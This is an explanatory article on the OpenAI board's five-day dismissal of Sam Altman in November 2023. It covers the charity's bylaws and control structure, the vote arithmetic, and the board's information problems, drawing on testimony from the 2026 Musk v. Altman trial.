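# The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and what it showed about nonprofit control

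## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its legal power to dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In 2023 a charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company. The charity's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to outperform humans) would benefit humanity. Its nonprofit board could hire and dismiss the chief executive of the whole enterprise. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and had become the public face of the AI boom.

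The dismissal lasted five days. On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was removed from the board, which he had chaired, and resigned from the company the same day. By Monday, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft had by then offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow them. On 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

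OpenAI's governing documents are fairly clear that the board had the formal power to remove Altman, meaning the legal right to dismiss him by a vote. The five days between his dismissal and his return are strong evidence that it lacked the effective power to remove him, meaning the ability to make the dismissal last while the organisation kept working.

### The charity and the company beneath it

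Jonathan Levy, OpenAI's incorporator, signed its Delaware certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015. The certificate and the charity's first bylaws are in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity sent to the California attorney general. The certificate set up a non-stock corporation, which has no shares and so no shareholders. None of its income or assets could go to a director, an officer or any other private person. If the charity closed, its remaining assets would pass to another charity or to a government. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, sat on the board and pledged $1 billion in donations, according to OpenAI's court filing against him (2025).

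OpenAI's stated purpose has changed over the years. In that filing, OpenAI dated a single mission, AGI that benefits all humanity, to December 2015, but the certificate from that month does not mention AGI. Its purpose clause covers funding for the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, with open-source release "when applicable". By April 2025 the charity's articles included the AGI mission, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI staff against a planned restructuring. Neither wording sets a measurable target, so the directors had to judge for themselves whether a chief executive was serving the mission.

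Donations were not enough, so the board created a for-profit business, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give employees something close to shares. OpenAI announced it in March 2019. The business was usually called the capped-profit company because returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces how the parts of this structure fitted together.

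The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was the sole member, in effect the sole owner, of OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that was the general partner of OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, the general partner governs, while the limited partners (here the investors and employees) share in the returns. OpenAI LP held the majority of another company, in which Microsoft had a minority stake, and OpenAI GP LLC managed that company too. Whoever controlled the charity's board therefore controlled OpenAI GP LLC and, through it, everything below.

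The board's power to dismiss the chief executive depended little on share ownership. Aprill and colleagues inferred from a disclosure in the charity's tax return that it owned 50 per cent or less of the business. The charity could give up a growing share of future profits without losing authority, because its authority came from its positions as general partner and manager. It also had a tax reason to keep those positions. In St. David's Health Care System, a case about a hospital charity, a federal appeals court was willing to presume that a charity's work through a partnership furthers its charitable purpose, provided that the charity "retains control". A charity without control doesn't get that presumption, so its tax exemption is easier to challenge.

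Investors and staff signed documents containing these terms. In large purple boxes at the start, OpenAI warned that the general partner's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that the partnership might never make one. In the agreement for the company in which Microsoft invested, OpenAI also advised that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

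Nonprofits control other large businesses besides OpenAI. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) notes that foundations have long controlled Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex in Europe. The arrangement is rarer in the United States but growing, and the paper's two American examples are OpenAI and the clothing company Patagonia.

### The six directors of November 2023

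Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, the independent directors, were D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that a board of six was unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

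At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The BBC reported that directors who left in these years often cited conflicts of interest, which are common among people who invest in technology or work in it.

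The bylaws suggest how seats on the board could have stayed empty. A new director needed the votes of a majority of the existing directors. On a board with three insiders and three outsiders, neither camp could seat a candidate whom the other opposed. This stalemate is an inference from the rules, and the seats may have stayed empty for other reasons.

### How the board could dismiss a chief executive

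The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 allow at most seven directors, so a board of nine implies a later amendment, which may have changed other rules as well. The voting rule seems to have stayed the same. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, found that before October 2025 a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. This is a second-hand summary of a witness for one side, but it agrees with the 2016 text.

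Under the bylaws, the charity's "members" chose the directors, and the members were the directors then serving. (Under the 2015 certificate the corporation has no members, so the bylaws give that role to the directors.) The board therefore elected its own successors, set its own size and could remove any director with or without cause. Only the directors, as members, could amend the bylaws, and no one outside the board had a vote.

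The chief executive was an officer of the charity, and OpenAI's officers served "at the pleasure of the Board". The board could remove an officer with or without cause, subject to any rights under an employment contract. On 17 November the directors gave Altman's lack of candour as their reason, but the dismissal would have been just as valid without one. The reason mattered a great deal to the staff, the investors and the public, so it affected the board's effective power but not its legal power.

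The board could dismiss the chief executive at a special meeting, which the president or any two directors could call, so two of the independent directors could have called one on their own. Each director was entitled to 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but the bylaws did not require it to state the meeting's purpose. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could pass a motion. Each director had one vote, and the chair had no tie-breaking vote. The bylaws did not bar a chief executive from voting on his own dismissal, but directors also had to follow any separate conflict-of-interest policy, which may have covered this.

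A meeting on these terms would have given Altman and Brockman two days' warning, a drawback for directors who wanted to move quickly and quietly. Brockman, however, had no warning. He wrote afterwards that Sutskever told Altman of his dismissal in a video call at noon on the Friday, with every director except Brockman present, and told Brockman of his own removal in a separate call a little later. It was unusual for a board's chair to know nothing of such a meeting, since chairs normally decide when a board meets (Fortune, 2023).

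If the noon call was the board meeting at which the directors voted, and the 2016 rule on notice still held, Brockman should have been given notice. But the bylaws also allowed the directors to dismiss Altman in two steps without a meeting or notice. The board could act without a meeting if every director consented in writing, which would have required Altman to sign his own dismissal. Members, however, could act in writing without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed to win a vote with everyone present. The directors were the members, and members could remove a director. Four of the six could therefore have signed a document, as members, removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Those four would then have been the entire board and could have unanimously signed a second document dismissing Altman as chief executive.

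The bylaws, at least as written in 2016, provided a lawful way to act without notice, but they do not show whether the four directors used it. Atkins (2026) reported that witnesses at a 2026 trial accused the board of following bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, while outside experts thought poor governance was more likely to blame.

The charity's bylaws cover only the charity's own officers, but Altman ran the company that built ChatGPT. The board's authority extended to that business because the board controlled the general partner and manager, which governed the business. OpenAI assumed this authority in its announcement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman*, which called the charity "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

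Delaware law gave the directors wide discretion. Aprill and colleagues explain that the state has no separate statute for nonprofit corporations, so the statute written for businesses also governs charities incorporated there. Shareholders in an ordinary business can vote out a board that has dismissed a chief executive they like, but OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders. Its directors were bound by fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of loyalty and care, which they owed to the charity in light of its charitable purposes.

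Very few people other than the Delaware attorney general could enforce that duty. A Delaware court might in rare cases let a private party sue, and directors whom the board had ousted might have a claim against those who stayed. California's attorney general may have had some authority over charitable assets in that state, but only Delaware had authority over who sat on the board, and Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. NPR wrote in *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*, a story carried by WABE, that the board had "complete, unchecked power" to remove the chief executive. That slightly overstates the board's legal power but is about right as a description of what was likely to happen in court.

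OpenAI's investors could not elect or remove a director, call a meeting or veto a dismissal. Microsoft had committed $13 billion and had no seat on the board, though its contracts gave it other kinds of leverage. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure in which the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company that employees and investors owned, and quoted an investor who said that nobody had told the investors what was coming. A week before the dismissal, the nonprofit's control had looked like a selling point. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris on 10 November whether it would rather get its technology from a nonprofit or from a company under one man's complete control, alluding to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg.

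Like the firms that funded OpenAI, its several hundred employees had no formal say in who ran the company. They were not members of the charity, and they had signed agreements that put the obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stakes.

### Counting the votes

With all six directors voting, a motion needs four votes to pass, because a tied motion fails. Altman and Brockman could hardly have been expected to vote for Altman's dismissal, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote, and he gave it.

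The quorum rule complicates this a little. A motion needed a majority of the directors *present*, so three votes could win if only four or five directors attended. If Sutskever had stayed away and Altman and Brockman had attended, the three independent directors would have won, three to two. If Altman and Brockman had stayed away too, there would have been no quorum and no vote. If Sutskever had attended but abstained, the motion would have failed with all six directors present, because it needed a fourth vote, but passed with Altman and Brockman absent. So if Sutskever had stayed neutral, the result would have depended on whether Altman and Brockman chose to attend. With his active support, the motion could pass whether or not they did. Acting without notice required four signatures regardless of attendance.

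The margin was one vote, and small changes to the board would have eliminated it. The table shows the vote count for several boards, assuming every director is present and votes.

| Board | Votes needed | Votes to dismiss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual six | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| The same six, with Sutskever opposed | 4 | 3 | Fails |
| Nine: the three who left in 2023 still there and opposed | 5 | 4 | Fails |
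| Six: an ally of Altman in place of one independent director | 4 | 3 | Fails |
| Five: one independent director gone, the seat empty | 3 | 3 | Passes |

If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have needed a fifth vote. Nobody knows whether any of the three would have joined them after hearing what the independent directors had heard. Still, the departures clearly made a dismissal easier, because the four did not have to persuade a fifth director or trust that person to keep the plan secret.

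The last two rows bear on a dispute that autumn over Toner's place on the board. If she had simply left, the other two independent directors and Sutskever would still have had a majority, with three votes of five. If someone friendlier to Altman had replaced her, they would have needed another director to change sides. Filling a seat required a majority, as did removing a director. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together had three votes of six, one short of what they needed to remove Toner or anyone else. The three independent directors were also one vote short until Sutskever joined them.

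The vote also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving four directors, so three votes now made a majority. The three independent directors could act without Sutskever. If he changed his mind, he would need the support of at least two of them to bring Altman back.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the sworn testimony about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk that was not about the dismissal. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he had by then contributed $38 million and proposed to take control of OpenAI, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and first sued OpenAI in February 2024.

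Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided over the case that reached trial, in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the charity he had funded towards profit, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked for tens of billions of dollars and a reversal of the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles. In effect, he was asking a judge for the lasting removal of Altman that the board had failed to achieve. OpenAI replied that Musk had placed no conditions on his donations and was trying to hurt a rival, and it brought counterclaims.

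In the case, the dismissal served as evidence of how OpenAI's leaders had treated the charity. In 2025 lawyers took depositions (sworn interviews before trial) from most of the people involved. The newsletter Sources lists Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among them. Parts of the depositions became public in early 2026, along with thousands of pages of other evidence. A trial followed in April and May, with three weeks of testimony.

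The depositions are the richest source on the dismissal, but they need careful reading. Lawyers chose the questions to win a case about donations and corporate form. Altman was defending his job, Musk was attacking a competitor, and the former directors had their own decision to justify. Before the trial, the judge said the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". Musk's lawyer opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so."

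The jury did not have to answer that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation. Fortune (2026) reported a three-year limit, and International Business Times reported a separate cut-off for each claim: August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk had come before those dates. The latest date, August 2022, was fifteen months before the board dismissed Altman.

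The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that she was expected to rule later in writing, but according to the German broadcaster DW, she accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict (The Decoder, 2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust, and they did not reach the claim against Microsoft. They also did not decide whether Altman had misled his board, whether the board had followed its own bylaws, or whether it had been right to dismiss him. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against Altman in his dispute with the directors of 2023.

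Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law described the dispute as headed there with its core claims untested. In July 2026, International Business Times still described the appeal as something Musk had promised. By then xAI had brought an appeal in the same court, but in a different suit over trade secrets.

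## What the board could learn about the company

The four directors who dismissed Altman had the votes, but they also had to know enough about him to use them well. Part-time directors with no staff learn about a company mostly from its managers, and above all from the chief executive they have to judge. OpenAI's three independent directors all had careers elsewhere. In a 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner called the chief executive a board's "main source of information about the company" and said that a board that can't trust his word is in an impossible position. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley described the same dependence in her deposition. She had been cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, but it needed leaders who kept the board informed.

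Directors can't know about things nobody tells them, and an example with invented numbers shows the consequences. Suppose ten things happen each year that a board ought to hear about. A forthright chief executive forgets to report one of them, while an evasive one withholds five. The directors have a one-in-five chance of learning about each omission from the news. The chance that they learn of at least one in a year is 20 per cent with the forthright chief executive and about 67 per cent with the evasive one. If a director initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the chief executive is evasive, one year with such a discovery should raise that to about 27 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify a dismissal. Three such years in a row would raise it to about 81 per cent.

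This is roughly how the directors described their change of mind. Toner said that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and that the four directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents. The reasoning is sound as long as directors also count the times he told them things promptly, which people who already suspect a colleague may not do.

### Where the directors got their information

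Board meetings were the directors' formal channel for learning about the company. Altman sat on the board and Brockman chaired it, so directors had to ask any awkward questions there in front of the two men who ran the company. Altman had once preferred a different arrangement, suggesting in a June 2015 email to Musk that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the email.

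Management's disclosures gave the board the information it needed at least some of the time. OpenAI considered a large energy supply agreement with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The board knew about their interest and neither man voted on the deal, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Zilis, who was then a director, testified that the proposal still gave her a bad feeling because it was a major bet on an unproven technology, but she had the facts she needed to object. Disclosure fails when a manager omits or misstates something and the directors have no other source to check.

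Executives could also take their concerns directly to the directors. Sutskever did so in autumn 2023, supporting his complaints with memos that drew on screenshots from Murati. This channel is weak because executives choose when to speak. In his deposition of October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Although Sutskever was a director himself, he seems to have kept his doubts from most of the board during that time. Executives may also have personal quarrels or ambitions, and directors who hardly know them will find it hard to allow for these.

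The board's remaining sources were outsiders and the press. Microsoft worked closely with OpenAI and knew its products well, but the directors did not ask Microsoft, or any other investor or customer, for its views before they dismissed Altman. Toner testified that the board often learned of major OpenAI news from Twitter, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. A director who learns of a product at the same time as the public is too late to advise against launching it.

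When directors did not know something, the chief executive may have withheld or misstated it, or the directors may never have asked. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same incident, and which ones the evidence supports varies considerably across the reported cases.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner testified that she found out about the launch of November 2022 by seeing screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives the same account of her evidence. (Piedmont Exedra attached the complaint to "ChatGPT-4", which is probably a slip.)

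Zilis supported her account, saying that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But she had left the board months before Altman's dismissal, and she sent him a kind message when it happened.

"The board" can't mean every director here, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors. It is hard to believe that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, did not know about ChatGPT. Any of the three could have told the other six directors. As chief executive, Altman had the main responsibility for keeping the board informed, but Sutskever, who later voted with the independent directors, seems to have been silent too.

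OpenAI has not answered the point directly. It did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment for *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the replacement board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, but he did not address the launch. At trial, Altman said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it.

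The best defence of Altman, made by other people, is that nobody at OpenAI knew ChatGPT's launch would be momentous, so nobody hid a momentous launch from the directors. Staff reportedly regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use its underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. That makes the omission easier to forgive, though it does not explain why Toner had come to expect such omissions. Two directors have now testified that the board had no notice of the launch. Neither has accused Altman of saying anything false about it, so at most he withheld information.

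### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund was a venture fund that invested in young companies. Toner said that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund, even though he constantly claimed to be "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". Her account implies that this claim was untrue.

Altman testified under oath that he had temporarily served as general partner, the partner who governs a fund. He said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that putting anyone else in the position would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said that he had never received any money from the fund and that he recused himself from transactions in which he had an interest (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

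If this is right, Toner's claim that Altman "owned" the fund and Altman's claim that he "held" a position in it may describe the same legal fact. His statement that he had no financial interest may also have been true in the sense that the fund never paid him. But he did not say whether he had told the board, at least in the answer Lopatto and Field reported. Directors deciding whether a colleague is independent need to know that he controls a fund with the company's name on it, even if it pays him nothing. The charge that he withheld information is therefore still unanswered. Whether he also misstated his interest depends on what he and the directors understood "financial interest" to mean. Board minutes and the fund's legal papers could settle much of this.

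It is also unclear how much the fund mattered. Field and Lopatto (2026) wrote that the directors removed Altman mainly because he was not candid about his interests in it, but Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026).

### Safety reviews

Toner's broadest accusation was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The best known was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. This body was separate from the nonprofit board. Toner testified that its procedures became "less slapdash" over time.

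Following the review process mattered more at OpenAI than it would at most companies. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. Directors therefore had little hope of checking whether a model was dangerous, but they could check whether the people responsible had reviewed it. If Altman wrongly told them that a model had been reviewed or did not need a review, they lost that check as well.

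Witnesses described two releases that bypassed the Deployment Safety Board. Toner learned that one was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, called this a test rather than a release. Either way, it was Microsoft that went ahead. The incident is good evidence that the joint reviews were easy to avoid, but weak evidence against Altman unless he knew about it and kept it from the directors.

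The other release, GPT-4 Turbo, came in November 2023, the month of the dismissal, and here Altman is accused of misstatement. Toner testified that it went out without a review and that Altman had told the board it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. McCauley gave a similar account in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, which placed the launch in India. Neither Harrison Dupré nor Piedmont Exedra mentions India, and the reporter who does may have confused the two releases.

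Much of this account may come from Murati alone, though it sounds like the evidence of three witnesses. Sutskever's memo to the independent directors included a section on the same episode, and he said in his deposition that all its screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a review or whether Altman had wanted one. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati's sworn testimony is still direct evidence of what Altman told her, but Kwon is the person best placed to confirm or contradict her.

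Taylor replied to Toner in 2024 that the WilmerHale review had found that concerns about product safety were not behind the board's decision. Murati also testified that her own issue with Altman was his "creating chaos", not safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Both statements could be true even if Altman misinformed the board, because a director who thought a model was safe could still object to a false account of how the company checked it.

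### What the directors did not ask

OpenAI's lawyers suggested that the directors were to blame for some of their own ignorance. They asked Sutskever how often he had seen Toner and McCauley at the company. He said McCauley came about as often as there were board meetings. He said both women attended meetings in person "from time to time", and he didn't think Toner had come to every one. He believed she lived in Washington at least part of the time. When the lawyers asked how well the two knew OpenAI's operations, he said they seemed to have some familiarity but that he found it hard to judge.

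None of this is very damaging, because Sutskever's memory was vague, directors can attend by video, and a director who visits every week may still hear only what managers choose to tell her. The evidence about how the directors handled the complaints is more serious. Sutskever's memo suggested several colleagues they might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had followed this up and recalled no discussion of it with the other directors. He had not spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses either, because "it didn't occur to me". Field and Lopatto reported that Toner, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, described a process in which neither Altman nor Brockman could give his side and the board did not look at their personnel files.

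The directors questioned few people because any executive they asked might warn Altman. Toner said they told almost no one except their lawyers, since they expected him to do everything in his power to stop them as soon as he suspected anything.

But secrecy explains only the last few weeks before the dismissal. No one was planning it in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and the directors could have demanded notice of every later launch. Toner said in the interview that the board had been trying to set up better structures and processes, but she did not describe them. Zilis remembered directors complaining, and Toner remembered being used to not being told, but the reports of their testimony include no mention of a rule to prevent another launch without notice.

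### David Schizer on ordinary practice

Musk's lawyers called Schizer, the Columbia law professor, to tell the jury what charities with for-profit arms normally do. He had also run a large nonprofit for three years. He said a charity's directors oversee the people who manage it rather than manage it themselves, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important responsibilities. If they decide he is not advancing the mission, Schizer said, it is appropriate to dismiss him.

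Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, then went through incidents that other witnesses had described and asked Schizer whether each was consistent with nonprofit custom. Schizer almost always said no. He said of Microsoft's use of GPT-4 without a safety review, "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem." He also said a board could not accept a false statement about safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, even if the model turned out to be safe.

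These answers were hypothetical. Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told anyone, and he was assuming that Molo would prove his facts. The jury decided the case on time limits and never ruled on those facts. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, the same as his consulting rate, and he put his total so far at between $300,000 and $375,000.

Randall Jackson, representing OpenAI, did little to contest Schizer's account of a board's duties. He pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to describe a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Jackson then asked whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission, given that the charity's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer said the charity could have had more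 if the board had done its job. Field and Lopatto thought the cross-examination weak, except when the defence asked whether Columbia's billions from hospitals and tuition meant that it had abandoned teaching and research. That is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI had become too commercial. The defence's questions to Toner and Sutskever about how little they had checked were a better response on whether a chief executive must keep his directors informed.

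Schizer's standard is demanding for directors as well. He testified that the charity gave up significant value, both when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it received in return. Zilis voted for the 2023 agreement, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were also on the board that year. If Schizer is right, the board did not do enough to find out what a very large transaction was worth, and Altman's lack of candour does not fully explain that failure.

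### What better channels would have changed

Even one employee who reported to the independent directors could have helped. That person could have asked for launch plans, read the Deployment Safety Board's records and found out who legally controlled the Startup Fund. Such requests are routine, so Altman would not have learned from them that anyone was thinking of dismissing him. Checking whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a review might have taken an afternoon. In the invented example above, suppose this employee catches four-fifths of what the chief executive leaves out. The directors would then discover about four omissions a year by the evasive chief executive and fewer than one by the forthright one, and they would not need three years to tell them apart.

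Regular private meetings with senior executives would have helped the directors learn about things that leave no record. If they had met Murati, Sutskever and Kwon every few months without Altman, one more meeting in October 2023 would not have aroused suspicion. They could have asked Kwon what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo. They might also have heard complaints about Altman early enough to look into them properly.

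A confidential whistleblowing channel would have mattered most to ordinary employees, who, according to Toner, had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were frightened of him. It would still have produced only allegations, which someone would have had to investigate. It would probably have done little for Sutskever, a director who could already speak to the others whenever he liked. He waited because he thought most of them were on Altman's side, and a safer way to complain would not have changed that.

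Altman had himself proposed stronger controls in emails to Musk in October and November 2015. He suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He also planned to write into the bylaws that the directors must consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and to refer to the rule in researchers' contracts. Under such a rule, a chief executive would gain nothing by keeping a dangerous product from the board, because he couldn't launch it without the directors' consent. But someone would still have to decide which products were dangerous enough to need consent. That would probably have been OpenAI's managers, who reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview in November 2022.

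## The charge that Altman was "not consistently candid"

The directors gave their reason for dismissing Altman in two sentences of a notice on OpenAI's website. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The board therefore no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

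The directors worded the charge carefully. "Consistently" implies that Altman was candid some of the time, and the charge covers only what he told the board, not what he told staff, investors or the public. They also did not call him a liar. That would have required showing that he knew a statement was false, whereas a chief executive can fail to be candid just by leaving things out. But the directors did claim that his conduct had kept them from doing their job properly.

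In their announcement, the directors named no incident, date or subject, and did not mention safety, money or any breach of the law, so readers could not tell how serious Altman's alleged lack of candour was. They also gave no reason for removing Brockman as chair. They said he would stay on as an executive, although Sutskever had sent the independent directors a memo criticising him too. Brockman wrote on X that he and Altman were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

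Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, tried to explain the dismissal in a memo to staff, which was seen by Axios, whose story the blog mjtsai (2023) quoted. Lightcap wrote that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. That is milder than what the directors had alleged, since two sides can share the blame for a breakdown. The memo is useful evidence that management knew of no financial scandal, but it reveals little about the directors' thinking, because Lightcap had not taken part in the vote and was trying to calm frightened staff.

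Sutskever's later testimony cast doubt on the claim of a "deliberative review process". When OpenAI's lawyers asked him about the process in his October 2025 deposition, he called it "rushed" and said he thought this was because the board was inexperienced in board matters.

### A pattern instead of a single act

Toner explained the lack of a specific incident by saying that no single one had decided the matter. In recorded testimony at the 2026 trial, she said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" among themselves. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that she said the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". She said one starting point for the decision was that Sutskever had confided some concerns of his own.

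Resistance to oversight is a separate complaint from dishonesty, because a chief executive can openly argue with his board or ignore its requests. In their notice, the directors mentioned resistance only by saying that Altman had hindered them. The two complaints may have been hard to separate in practice, since a director who asks for a document and never gets it doesn't know whether the chief executive is hiding something or just thinks the request is a nuisance.

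I think a board can reasonably dismiss someone for a pattern of conduct even if it would not have dismissed him for any single part of it. Suppose a bookkeeper makes only small errors, but so many that the owner has to check every figure. No single error would justify dismissal, but the owner is now doing the bookkeeper's job. Directors who can't take a chief executive's word are in a similar position, except that they don't have the means to check everything. They don't need to prove that he meant to mislead them, because unreliable information is a problem for them whatever its cause.

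This argument could justify dismissing almost anybody. Altman could have answered an allegation about a particular document on a particular day, but an allegation about a pattern is very hard for anyone to answer. Anyone who has managed several hundred people has told two of them things that weren't quite consistent, and a motivated colleague could probably fill fifty pages with examples. So a charge of this kind needs incidents specific enough to check, and some idea of how often the person was straightforward. The directors did have a file of incidents.

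### The Sutskever memos

Sutskever compiled the file at the independent directors' request. He said in his deposition that they asked him to collect supporting screenshots after he had talked to them about Altman. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three, and he could not remember when he received it.

Sutskever, who wanted the directors to dismiss Altman, wrote on the first page of his memo to them that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He confirmed under oath that this was his view at the time. He had told the directors so before sending the memo, and they had shared his concern.

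Sutskever was afraid the memo would leak, so he sent it by a form of email that disappears after reading. Only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner received it. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not sent it to Altman, Sutskever replied that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would "just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote and sent a similar memo about Brockman.

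The fear may have been reasonable, since Altman was back in charge five days after the vote. But secrecy made the evidence less reliable, because nobody with an interest in contradicting the memo read it before the directors acted on it.

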